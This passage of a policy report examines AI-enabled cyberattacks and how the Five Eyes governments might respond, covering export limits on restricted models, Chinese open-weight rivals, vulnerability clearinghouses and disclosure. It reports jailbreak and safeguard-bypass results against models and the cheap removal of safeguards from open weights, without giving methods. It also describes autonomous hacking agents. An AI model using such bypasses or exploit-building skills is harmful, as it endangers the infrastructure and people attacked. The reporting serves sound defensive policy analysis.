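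The experts were more accurate about finding flaws. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model in targeted searches for vulnerabilities. Zhipu had published GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the Commerce Department's letter. The Next Web reports that the jailbreak behind that letter involved asking Anthropic's model to read code and identify flaws, so the government acted over the skill in which Anthropic's lead was smallest.

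American competitors were even closer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones about as often as Mythos Preview had in April, and it stayed on sale throughout the ban. Restricting one company's model gains little time if another company sells an equally capable one.

### How a capability spreads

Restricting who may use American models does not stop rivals from building the capability themselves. The Chinese company Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company kept GLM-5.2's base model and attributes every improvement to post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on general text and code. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2.

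Access restrictions may slow distillation, because a rival needs access to a model to collect its answers. The House chairmen cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) mentions an unproven suggestion that GLM-5.2 learned from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

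It is less clear how much hacking skill a model gains through distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. That would make sense if the American models refused to write exploits, leaving few examples to train on. But dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes an in-house test in which GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting real flaws, including one that let an intruder take over accounts at a large American bank.

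Theft of a model's parameters would end the lead at once, since the thief would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards. Approved users can leak parameters too. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the parameters online. Developers can avoid that risk by keeping a model on their own servers and letting partners use it there, though an intruder or an employee could still copy it.

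Attackers can also rent access through resold or disguised accounts. A developer has to keep checking even a short list of approved users, because a legitimate customer can lose a password or sell access.

Safeguards are the last barrier for a model on general sale, and their effectiveness varies widely. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the comparison, and a determined attacker would try more sophisticated techniques. Even good safeguards don't last on an open-weight model. The House chairmen estimate that anyone can strip them from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing.

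Zhipu at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and withheld its parameters for two weeks. This gave the partners a short head start, and nobody can recall the model now that the parameters have been released.

Many attackers do not need a model this strong. The intruder who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House chairmen cite. The British testers estimated that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with either Opus model. Restricting the newest American models does not prevent attacks with cheap models that people have already downloaded.

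A capability can also be available for some time before anyone does serious harm with it. By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this point in an argument against banning open models, which Blanco summarises. The lack of a known attack is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can run the model privately and investigators may never learn which model was used. Still, criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and defenders can use that time.

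### What defenders do with the time

Fasano and colleagues credit the limited release of Mythos Preview with giving trusted defenders a head start, but few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger had a recorded fix by November.

A fix that reaches users slowly can even help attackers. Firefox's code is public, and its developers often publish a repair weeks before users receive the update that contains it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used such repairs to find the flaws they fixed, then built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

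Project Glasswing and similar schemes therefore need to get updates to users quickly as well as find flaws. If an approved defender finds 100 flaws in an open-source program and its maintainers publish the repairs a month before the update, anyone with GLM-5.3 can spend that month using the repairs to write exploits. Maintainers could shorten the wait or keep security repairs private until the update is ready. Both take staff that many volunteer projects lack, so some of the money spent on finding flaws would do more good if spent on releasing fixes.

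### Whether chip controls slow rivals

Chip controls work earlier, by making it harder for rivals to train strong models. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chinese developers have partly made up for this by renting American chips in data centres abroad.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts that practice. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The licence applies to physical chips, so the rule seems to avoid much of the legal argument over whether using a model remotely is an export.

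Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This prediction covers one company in the worst case, and the rule is too new to have had a measurable effect.

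Even if the prediction is right, the lead would grow only by months. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each is five months behind the frontier on release. The developer's lag grows from five months to 11 before the next release, and averages eight. With yearly releases, the lag would grow from five months to 17 and average 11. This three-month gain would be smaller if several developers released models at different times. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in three successive months, so the rule would have to slow most Chinese developers to make much difference.

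Zhipu's record is a reason to expect only modest results from restricting access. The company produced GLM-5.3 while on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. It made its models much better at hacking without training a new base model, so it could keep improving them for a while even if large training runs became harder. American chip controls may have kept Zhipu from catching up completely, but nobody can know how it would have done without them.

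### Whether restriction drives users to Chinese models

American companies were already adopting Chinese models before the June ban. The two House committees began their investigation in April and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that companies choose these models for their low cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and quality. The ban on Mythos and Fable therefore cannot explain most of this adoption.

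*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that open models become more attractive as the US government and American companies tighten access to their technology, so restrictions may have increased demand for open models. The argument is most convincing when applied to cyber defenders who need a model during an emergency and cannot wait for approval. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

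An American restriction does less harm to defenders who cannot get Mythos if they can use a Chinese model once attackers have it. But the House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). A water company could then have neither model while criminals used the Chinese one freely.

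The chairmen have reasonable security concerns. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, so its customers may not know which model they are using. The chairmen compare this to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone networks bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They also warn that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. Users who switched to Chinese models to avoid US restrictions could then face Chinese restrictions, although they would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

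The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative. A strong American open-weight model would give defenders who are shut out a substitute they could trust, but attackers could download it too. The government could limit that risk by supporting models that are good at finding and fixing flaws but poor at building exploits. Developers could separate these skills only partly, because they overlap and defenders often build an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real.

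### How long a restriction should last

The most plausible estimate from the 2026 evidence is that the best closed models lead downloadable ones in hacking by four to seven months. If that holds, a downloadable model will match the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. The lead could shrink if developers find cheaper training methods, or end in a day if someone steals a closed model. It could grow if the chip rule slows most of China's laboratories.

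The evidence favours giving a wide range of defenders a short period of early access, and applying this to all models of similar strength. General release should come before attackers are likely to have an equivalent model. Safeguards should focus on preventing users from building exploits, since rival models already match the best American ones at finding flaws. The evidence gives little support to a ban on foreign users, which shuts out allied defenders and does not slow Zhipu's own training. Chip controls are more promising against foreign developers, but they take longer to work and cannot recall a model already public.

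The US government's 30-day head start could use up between a seventh and a quarter of the lead before any hospital or bank begins looking for flaws.

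## What could five governments do together against AI-enabled attacks?

To use whatever lead they have over attackers, the five governments would have to warn victims, get software repaired and stop intruders. They have done all three together before, mostly against Chinese and Russian hackers. They are well practised at issuing joint warnings but take much longer to name culprits. They have no public arrangement for sharing information about unpatched flaws, or for lending one another strong AI models in an emergency.

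### Sharing warnings and signs of attack

Joint warnings are the easiest measure, because each cyber agency can already publish advice on its own authority. After an intrusion, investigators collect signs that other victims can search for, such as the intruder's internet addresses, files and typical commands. The agencies can share these with partners in secret or publish them together.

In May 2023 the five countries' agencies jointly exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into American critical infrastructure. In February 2024 they warned that the group had stayed inside some victims' networks for at least five years, and that its targets included water systems. The hackers mostly used tools already built into the victims' computers and left few suspicious files to look for, so the agencies described how the group behaved.

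Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into telephone companies. Britain did not sign the first joint guidance in December 2024, but all five countries and eight others signed a fuller advisory in August 2025. It named three Chinese companies and traced the activity back to at least 2021. Investigators had seen the hackers use known flaws but no zero-days, so prompt patching would have made the intrusions much harder.

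Both warnings came years after the break-ins began, but some intruders using ARTEX, the free hacking agent, gained privileged access in under three hours. An agent can also change its address and rewrite its tools for each victim, so lists of known addresses and tools soon go out of date. Its behaviour stays recognisable for longer, since thousands of failed logins in a minute look much the same at a bank in Sydney as at a clinic in Leeds. The agencies would do best to share descriptions of such behaviour in a form that security software can apply automatically.

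Companies own most of the raw information, and their lawyers worry about handing it over. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of attack with the government or with one another. The Congressional Research Service warns in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* that sharing between companies may collapse without the law. The law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and a stopgap now keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

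The Act does not protect an American company that warns a British agency directly, because its definition of who may receive protected information excludes foreign powers. The company has to tell the US government and rely on officials there to pass the warning on.

### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, in mid-July, about two weeks late.

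Suppose three banks scan the same payment program with the same model, and each finds the same 50 flaws. The program's maker receives 150 reports and has to work out that 100 are duplicates. If the banks instead send their reports to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, software removes the duplicates and helps check that the flaws are real. Engineers from government and industry then decide which to fix first. Next time, the clearinghouse can ask each bank to scan a different program.

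Vulnerability reports enter through VINCE, a disclosure platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and CISA already used. Officials also planned to use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Participation is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes a body that coordinates repairs but does not order them.

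No good public evidence yet shows that Gold Eagle has sped up repairs. The White House said in July that the programme was already taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. A month later, the specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) were mostly doubtful. Alex Stamos, who had organised the open letter against the June ban, saw no need for the programme, arguing that private companies were doing the work well and that Congress had already given CISA the government's part. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thought it could be valuable if it spared maintainers duplicate and false reports. But she said that the Carnegie Mellon team lacked the analysts for a programme of this size, and she urged officials to record a baseline now so that people could later tell whether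 it had helped.

Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, pointed out that people will still report most flaws to the software's maker first. He also thought checking whether flaws are real had become less of a problem, since companies had learned to filter out the models' false alarms. He saw more value in the government telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. That seems right, because intelligence agencies, unlike a volunteer who maintains free software, know which industries hostile states are probing.

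Companies have reasons to hesitate. A cyber security lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank reporting its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies had seen little detail about how the government would protect them, which matters most when a flaw has no fix yet. The law firm Wiley Rein suggests in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that contracts with participants could fill gaps in the 2015 Act. But one official told The Record that without the Act the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

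The clearinghouse also puts many unpatched flaws in one place. Moussouris called this a "bug jackpot" for hackers, who would otherwise have to break into more than a thousand projects and companies to get the same information. In late November, Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported a cyber incident at the Treasury's financial crime bureau. Nothing connects the incident to Gold Eagle, but the Treasury houses the clearinghouse.

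Neither the executive order nor the launch announcement gives allied governments a role. A British researcher can still report a flaw, since VINCE accepts reports from anyone, even anonymously, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. A Canadian software company can also receive reports. But the other four governments have no announced say in which flaws get priority, so a flaw in software that runs Australian railways but few American ones would probably be handled later.

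The five countries could coordinate without a shared database. Each could keep its own reports of software flaws and send the others a short notice naming the product, the severity and the expected date of the patch. Australia, for example, could use the notice to ask for a flaw to be given higher priority, and a thief who stole the notice would still have to find the flaw.

### How long to keep a flaw quiet

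The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and both publish once a patch is ready. According to SecPod's *What Happens After Mythos Finds a Vulnerability*, Anthropic follows this practice for flaws its models find, and a person checks each report before it goes out.

The five countries have published joint security advice before. In December 2021, a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records. The five countries' agencies issued joint instructions about two weeks later. In July 2022, an American review board reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw, but it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade.

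AI weakens the case for delaying disclosure of software flaws until they are fixed. In May a participant on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) proposed that maintainers assume any flaw found with a language model is "trivially discoverable by others" and stop keeping it secret while fixing it. The participant said maintainers of the Linux kernel and of software for the internet's address system had similar views.

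Publishing flaws early is sensible for popular free software, which many people are scanning with the same models and whose maintainers can often release a fix within days. It is riskier for a program that controls a chemical plant. Fewer people have a copy to search, and the plant may be unable to install a patch for weeks, so early publication could give attackers a flaw they would not have found. The five agencies could agree on different waiting times for the two cases, but software makers and researchers would still decide whether to follow them.

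### Agencies that both fix flaws and use them

The NSA and GCHQ report some of the security flaws they find to software makers, which protects customers, and keep others secret to break into foreign computers. In 2019 GCHQ's cyber agency reported a dangerous Windows flaw called BlueKeep to Microsoft, and the NSA reported another that became public in January 2020. The WannaCry ransomware spread through a flaw that the NSA had kept secret.

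Keeping a flaw secret can protect people too. If it lets GCHQ read the plans of a group preparing to attack hospitals, GCHQ can warn all the hospitals. But an agency knows what it gains from a flaw and can only guess at the harm if somebody else finds it. Both governments have published procedures for weighing the gain against the harm.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2017 | November 2018 |
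| Who decides | A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and State | GCHQ experts, then a GCHQ board; the head of the cyber agency settles hard cases |
| Starting point | Disclose unless there is an overriding reason not to | Disclose unless there is an overriding reason not to |
| Review of flaws kept secret | Every year | At least every year |
| Outside check | Reports to Congress | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge |
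| Flaws from partners | Agreements with partners can limit disclosure | Exempt if the partner has already been through a similar process |

The American board has a broader membership, including departments that represent businesses. In Britain, an intelligence agency decides matters in which it has a stake, although its cyber defenders make the final decision and a judge can inspect the records.

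The alliance has a weakness in how it handles flaws shared between partners. If the American board decides to keep a software flaw secret and the NSA then shares it with GCHQ, the British process need not review it again, so nobody would have to check how many British hospitals run the software. The simplest remedy would be for each country to check its own exposure before accepting a flaw from a partner, and to have the right to ask for disclosure.

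Both procedures were designed for small numbers of flaws. The US government disclosed 39 through its process in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. If its agencies' models now found 3,000 a year, a board that meets monthly would face 250 at each meeting and need about 42 hours to spend ten minutes on each. It would have to delegate nearly all of them, so whoever wrote the rules for the delegates would in effect make those decisions.

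AI also makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders would find 5.7% of them within a year. If models raised the chance of discovery to 10% a month, outsiders would find 72% within a year (1 − 0.9^12), so an annual review would usually come too late.

The agencies already have the tools to create this problem. The NSA and CISA have reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks (CPO Magazine). The chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, which carries out military hacking, said the command intends to deploy the strongest models it can get from any country (Sabin, 2026, *Future of Cybersecurity*). Morgan Adamski, a former senior American cyber official, expects an argument over whether to disclose what the models find or keep it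 secret (*IC Technology & Surveillance*, 2026).

A better rule for large numbers of flaws would be to disclose each one automatically after a few days unless an agency objects, with a fixed limit on objections. An agency allowed to keep 20 flaws secret a year would have to choose the ones it really needs. The limit itself could stay secret, as long as a judge or a congressional committee could check it.

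Gold Eagle needs an explicit ban on exploiting reported flaws. The American procedure exempts flaws that researchers report for rapid disclosure, so no board can vote to keep them secret. But the NSA advises the clearinghouse, and the exemption doesn't stop its staff from using a reported flaw in the weeks before it is patched. The agency would lose little under a ban, because the patch will soon remove the flaw anyway, and foreign companies would have more reason to trust the system.

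### Naming, sanctioning and prosecuting attackers

Each government decides for itself whom to blame for an attack. The five can publish a joint attribution, but they have to wait until all of them are satisfied. WannaCry struck in May 2017, and they jointly attributed it to North Korea that December.

In January 2024 Australia, Britain and the United States jointly sanctioned a Russian, Aleksandr Ermakov, over the October 2022 theft of 9.7 million people's records from the Australian health insurer Medibank. The sanctions made it a crime to do business with him, which includes paying him a ransom. It was Australia's first use of its cyber sanctions law. The sanctions came 15 months after the theft and could not recover the records, but they made it harder for him to profit from any later theft.

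In March 2024, when Britain and the United States sanctioned Chinese hackers, New Zealand publicly blamed a Chinese state-backed group for breaking into its parliament's network but had no law that allowed it to impose sanctions of its own. It would need new legislation to join the other four governments in sanctioning a Chinese group.

To prosecute hackers, governments need to be able to arrest them. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, directs the US attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it creates no new crime. It will not help much with hackers who stay in Russia or China, but some travel or live elsewhere. Israel, for example, arrested Rostislav Panev, a developer for the LockBit ransomware group, in August 2024 and sent him to the United States the following March.

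AI makes attribution harder when many groups use the same tool. Investigators used to recognise hackers partly by their homemade software, but ARTEX looks the same whether a teenager or a spy runs it. Closed models leave better evidence than downloaded ones because the developer can see who asked for what, as Anthropic could in the 2025 espionage campaign.

The five governments might get quicker results by targeting businesses that many attackers use. In February 2025 the same three countries sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that rented computers to LockBit. Illegal resellers of access to AI models would be a similar target, and the evidence against them is probably easier to publish than an intercepted message.

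### Disrupting attackers' systems

Police or military hackers can also seize an attacker's servers, delete stolen data or remove malicious software from hijacked machines. In December 2023 the FBI obtained court orders to clean hundreds of American home and small-office routers that Volt Typhoon had been using to hide. Many were old models that no longer received patches, so the hackers could infect them again. Researchers reported in November 2024 that the hackers were rebuilding the network.

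Britain's National Crime Agency led an operation against the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, with the FBI and police from several other countries, including Australia and Canada. They seized its website and took down 34 servers. The group was back online within days, but the agency reported in May that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% on average. The police had also taken over the group's control system and published details about its members, which made other criminals reluctant to work with it.

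Reputation matters less to an attacker who relies on an agent instead of accomplices, so this approach may work less well against AI-enabled groups. Losing a server matters less too, because an operator can copy the agent to a new machine in minutes. Seizing a server is still worthwhile if it holds stolen passwords or a list of victims whom the police can warn.

Each country needs its own legal authority to act against the servers used in an attack, which are often in another country. An American warrant does not cover a machine in Brazil, and a military operation there could harm relations with a friendly government. One partner may also be secretly watching a server that another wants to shut down. The intelligence agencies can settle such conflicts in private, but only if the police tell them before a shutdown.

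### Testing models and holding exercises together

Joint testing already has precedents. British and American government testers examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and then OpenAI's o1. In 2026 they evaluated the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* also describes this case. Open-weight models are the easiest to test jointly because each country can download them. To test a closed model, governments need the developer's permission, and the White House request of September showed that they may also need the US government's permission.

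The partners would gain most by dividing the work. Australia could test models on mining and port systems while Canada tested them on power grids. Each would have to trust the others' results, so they would need to agree beforehand on how many attempts to allow, how much computing power to use and whether to switch off the safeguards. The NSA's classified tests are poorly suited to this arrangement, because partners who cannot see the questions can't judge what a passing result shows.

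Joint exercises date back to at least February 2006, when all five countries took part in Cyber Storm, a large simulated cyberattack run by the US government. In June 2024 CISA held its first tabletop exercise on AI, in which officials and companies talked through an invented incident. International partners attended. That exercise and a second one contributed to a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and governments should share information about attacks on AI systems.

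The only public record of the exercises mentioned in Sydney is one sentence in the ministers' text from the Australian Department of Home Affairs. The ministers wrote that the countries had shared lessons from their "respective national" AI tabletop exercises, so each country had run its own. They did not say when the exercises took place, who took part, what scenarios they used or what the results were, and they did not announce a joint exercise.

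Some exercise results, such as which power station failed, should stay secret. Governments could publish the procedural lessons, such as whether officials knew whom to call at an AI company outside business hours. National exercises cannot test the hardest questions for the alliance, because a government acting alone never has to ask a partner for permission.

### Emergency access to strong models

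A defender facing an AI-enabled attack might need a restricted model within hours. The developer has to agree to supply it, and the US government may have to approve. In the nearest precedent, the US government took two weeks after the ban of 12 June to exempt even American operators of critical infrastructure.

The five governments could settle most of this in advance by giving each national cyber agency a standing account that it may open to a named company for, say, 30 days. The developer would record every request. The account would be more useful to software makers than to most victims, because software makers can repair every customer's copy.

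Such an account could be stolen or misused, and the US government might refuse to give up control over who uses it. One compromise would let the partner agency act at once and give US officials a day to object.

### An invented case: a flaw in water systems

Attacks on water systems have already happened. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, probably through a default password, and staff had to run the equipment by hand. The case below and its numbers are made up.

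A company with 40 staff in Auckland makes the software that 400 water utilities across all five countries use to control pumps and chemical dosing. An American security company with early access to a restricted model finds that the software runs certain commands without requiring a password.

- **Day 0 (private vendor):** Nothing obliges the security company to tell any government. It follows normal practice and writes to the maker. If an NSA model had found the flaw instead, officials could have kept it, and the maker might have heard nothing for a year.
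- **Day 1 (law):** The security company also reports the flaw through VINCE, because the 2015 Act protects it. Its lawyers advise against writing to New Zealand's cyber agency, which the Act does not cover.
- **Day 3 (secrecy):** CISA confirms the flaw and tells its four partners, on condition that they tell no one else before the patch. The British agency now knows that British water companies are vulnerable but can't tell them why.
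- **Day 4 (law and private vendor):** The maker asks to use the model to find similar mistakes. The AI company and officials in Washington agree the next day. Without the model, the patch would take until day 22.
- **Day 12 (private vendor):** The maker releases the patch, and the five agencies publish a joint warning. The maker chooses not to repair an older version that 100 of the utilities still run.
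- **Day 13:** An attacker compares the patched and unpatched software and builds an exploit with a downloaded model.
- **Day 14 (law):** British regulators press the larger water companies to act. CISA can only advise American utilities. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried in 2023 to add cyber security to inspections of water systems, but withdrew the rule after three states sued.
- **Day 17:** An intruder stops the pumps at a small American utility. Staff restart them by hand, and within hours the five agencies are sharing signs of the attack.
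- **Day 19 (law):** The FBI seizes the attacker's server in Virginia under a warrant. The agent resumes from a country that does not answer American requests.
- **Day 25 (secrecy):** An Australian intercept links the operator to a foreign intelligence service. Publishing it would reveal how Australia listens, so the five governments name nobody.

On day 30 the patch is 18 days old. If the 300 utilities that can use it halve the number still unpatched every 15 days, 131 of them are still vulnerable, or 231 with the 100 on the old version. If Washington had refused access to the model, the patch would have been only eight days old and 307 utilities would be vulnerable. But the attacker would also have got the clue ten days later, so the delay would have done the most harm if someone had found the flaw independently.

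The agencies had a better opportunity on day 3, when they could have urged every water utility, without saying why, to take its controllers off the internet. That would have helped even utilities on the old version. If half the utilities had disconnected their controllers, about 115 would be open to attack from the internet on day 30. But attackers would learn where to look from a sudden identical warning by five governments. The agencies could hide the signal by sending such requests to different industries every few weeks, including when they know of no new flaw, but utilities might then start to ignore them.

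## How does this fit with other security rules for AI?

Even without a joint Five Eyes rule, the AI company in the hypothetical water case has its own safety policy to follow. US officials may also have asked to see its model before release, and if it sells in Europe, it has duties under EU law. A Five Eyes agreement would be most useful for doing what these arrangements cannot.

The alliance can probably add most to existing rules by sharing secret intelligence about who is using AI to attack whom, which it can already do among all five countries. A new Five Eyes testing programme would largely repeat work that national institutes do together. The worst conflict so far has been between two members, when the United States asked developers to keep new models from British testers until it had tested them itself.

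| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who decides | Does it bind? | Who sees the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes texts of June and August 2026 | No stated level of capability | Agency heads and ministers | No | The governments, which published almost none |
| US memorandum on AI in national security | A US security agency buys, builds or uses AI | The heads of those agencies | Yes, on the agencies | Officials |
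| Executive Order 14409 | A secret level of hacking skill | The NSA director | Not formally | Officials, and others they choose to tell |
| National testing institutes | A developer's consent, or a model anyone can download | The institute and the developer | No | Both, with summaries for the public |
| AUKUS | A joint defence project | Australia, Britain and the United States | Through project agreements | The three governments and their contractors |
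| EU AI Act | A very large training run, or a Commission decision | The European Commission | Yes, with fines | The Commission, in confidence |
| Company policies | Thresholds the company wrote | The company's leaders | Mostly by the company's own promise | The company and outsiders it invites |

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It is nearly 40 pages long and covers a diverse set of issues, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Biden made the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, the developers' main contact for voluntary testing. He also told the NSA to build classified tests of models' hacking skills. The NSA therefore had a testing role well before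 Trump's order of June 2026, which added a threshold and early access for the government.

Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says Biden's memorandum burdened the government with "ideological mandates" and made it depend on single vendors.

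Trump's memorandum, which replaced Biden's, mainly covers how American soldiers and spies use AI, and it sets no threshold for dangerous models. Trump also dropped the commerce secretary from the list of officials it is addressed to. The Commerce Department's civilian testers kept working, but the new memorandum gives them no role. The NSA and the intelligence director had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Officials may publish those methods "where appropriate".

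Trump told the intelligence director to give priority to studying foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the secretary of state to plan how to share the findings with allies. This could directly help the Five Eyes, which already have secure channels for sharing them. For example, an Australian cyber agency that learned which Chinese models a hostile intelligence service was using could test its own defences against those models.

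Another passage supports the allies' argument. Trump wants several suppliers, and contracts ensuring that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Carney asked for much the same protection at Évian, but he was worried that Washington might order a cut-off.

Readers disagree about what the new memorandum signals. EPIC, an American privacy group, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare interprets the memorandum and the June executive order together as a turn towards caution in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). The order supports Klare's interpretation better than the memorandum does, since most of the memorandum's deadlines are for adopting AI faster.

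### Who tests models in each country

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for hacking, help with weapons and loss of control. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has no legal power to demand access to a model. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and its mission moved towards standards, national security and competitiveness, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* (2026).

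Canada opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It shares the initials CAISI with its US counterpart, which causes some confusion. Australia announced its own institute a year later. New Zealand had none at the end of 2025, so it relied on its cyber agency and on other countries' results.

Four of the five countries were founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Members have run joint tests to check whether different institutes get the same result from the same model, including one in 2025 that covered hacking by AI agents. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

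The network is the better place to agree on testing methods, because Japan and France need shared methods as much as Canada does, and agreeing on them doesn't require anyone to reveal secrets. If two institutes allow different numbers of attempts, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 10% chance of succeeding in a one-attempt test but a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

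However, the network can't easily discuss what intelligence agencies know about real attackers, because its members have no common arrangement for sharing secrets. The Five Eyes could take the network's public methods and add secret tests based on current attacks. That would also bring in New Zealand, which is outside the network.

Pairs of members have already started on parts of this. Besides its partnership with Canada, Britain recently signed a memorandum with Australia on AI safety and security. Britain and Australia promised to cooperate on emerging risks and testing methods, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (2026). Two-country deals are quicker to negotiate, but if every pair of the five members made one, they would have to keep ten deals consistent.

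### AUKUS includes three of the five

AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021. Its first part will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second, Pillar II, covers other advanced technology, including AI, cyber and undersea drones. Canada and New Zealand are not full members, but the three governments said in 2024 that they were consulting both countries about joining Pillar II projects.

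AUKUS builds AI for military use and does not judge whether commercial models are dangerous. In one project, the three countries put jointly designed AI on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft, where it speeds up analysis of sounds from floating sensors used to detect submarines. This barely overlaps with the Five Eyes' work on hacking.

AUKUS's treatment of export licences is the more useful precedent. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from licensing, after both had brought their own controls closer to American ones. Australia made it a crime to pass certain controlled technology to foreigners without a permit. The United States could offer a similar bargain for AI models, in which an ally would get lasting access and punish anyone who passed that access on.

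On 11 June 2026, the British and Australian ministers published their praise for AUKUS's AI work. The next day, the Commerce Department cut off British and Australian citizens' access to Mythos and Fable. The defence exemption did not prevent this because it covers military items under a different set of rules. An AUKUS deal on AI models would exclude Canada and New Zealand. Canada has its own older exemption for some defence goods, and New Zealand would have the least protection of the five countries.

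### What the EU requires

None of the five countries belongs to the EU, but their hospitals benefit from its AI Act because American developers have to meet its requirements to sell in Europe. A developer has extra duties if its general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

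A common estimate of the number of calculations is:

6 × parameters × pieces of text in the training data

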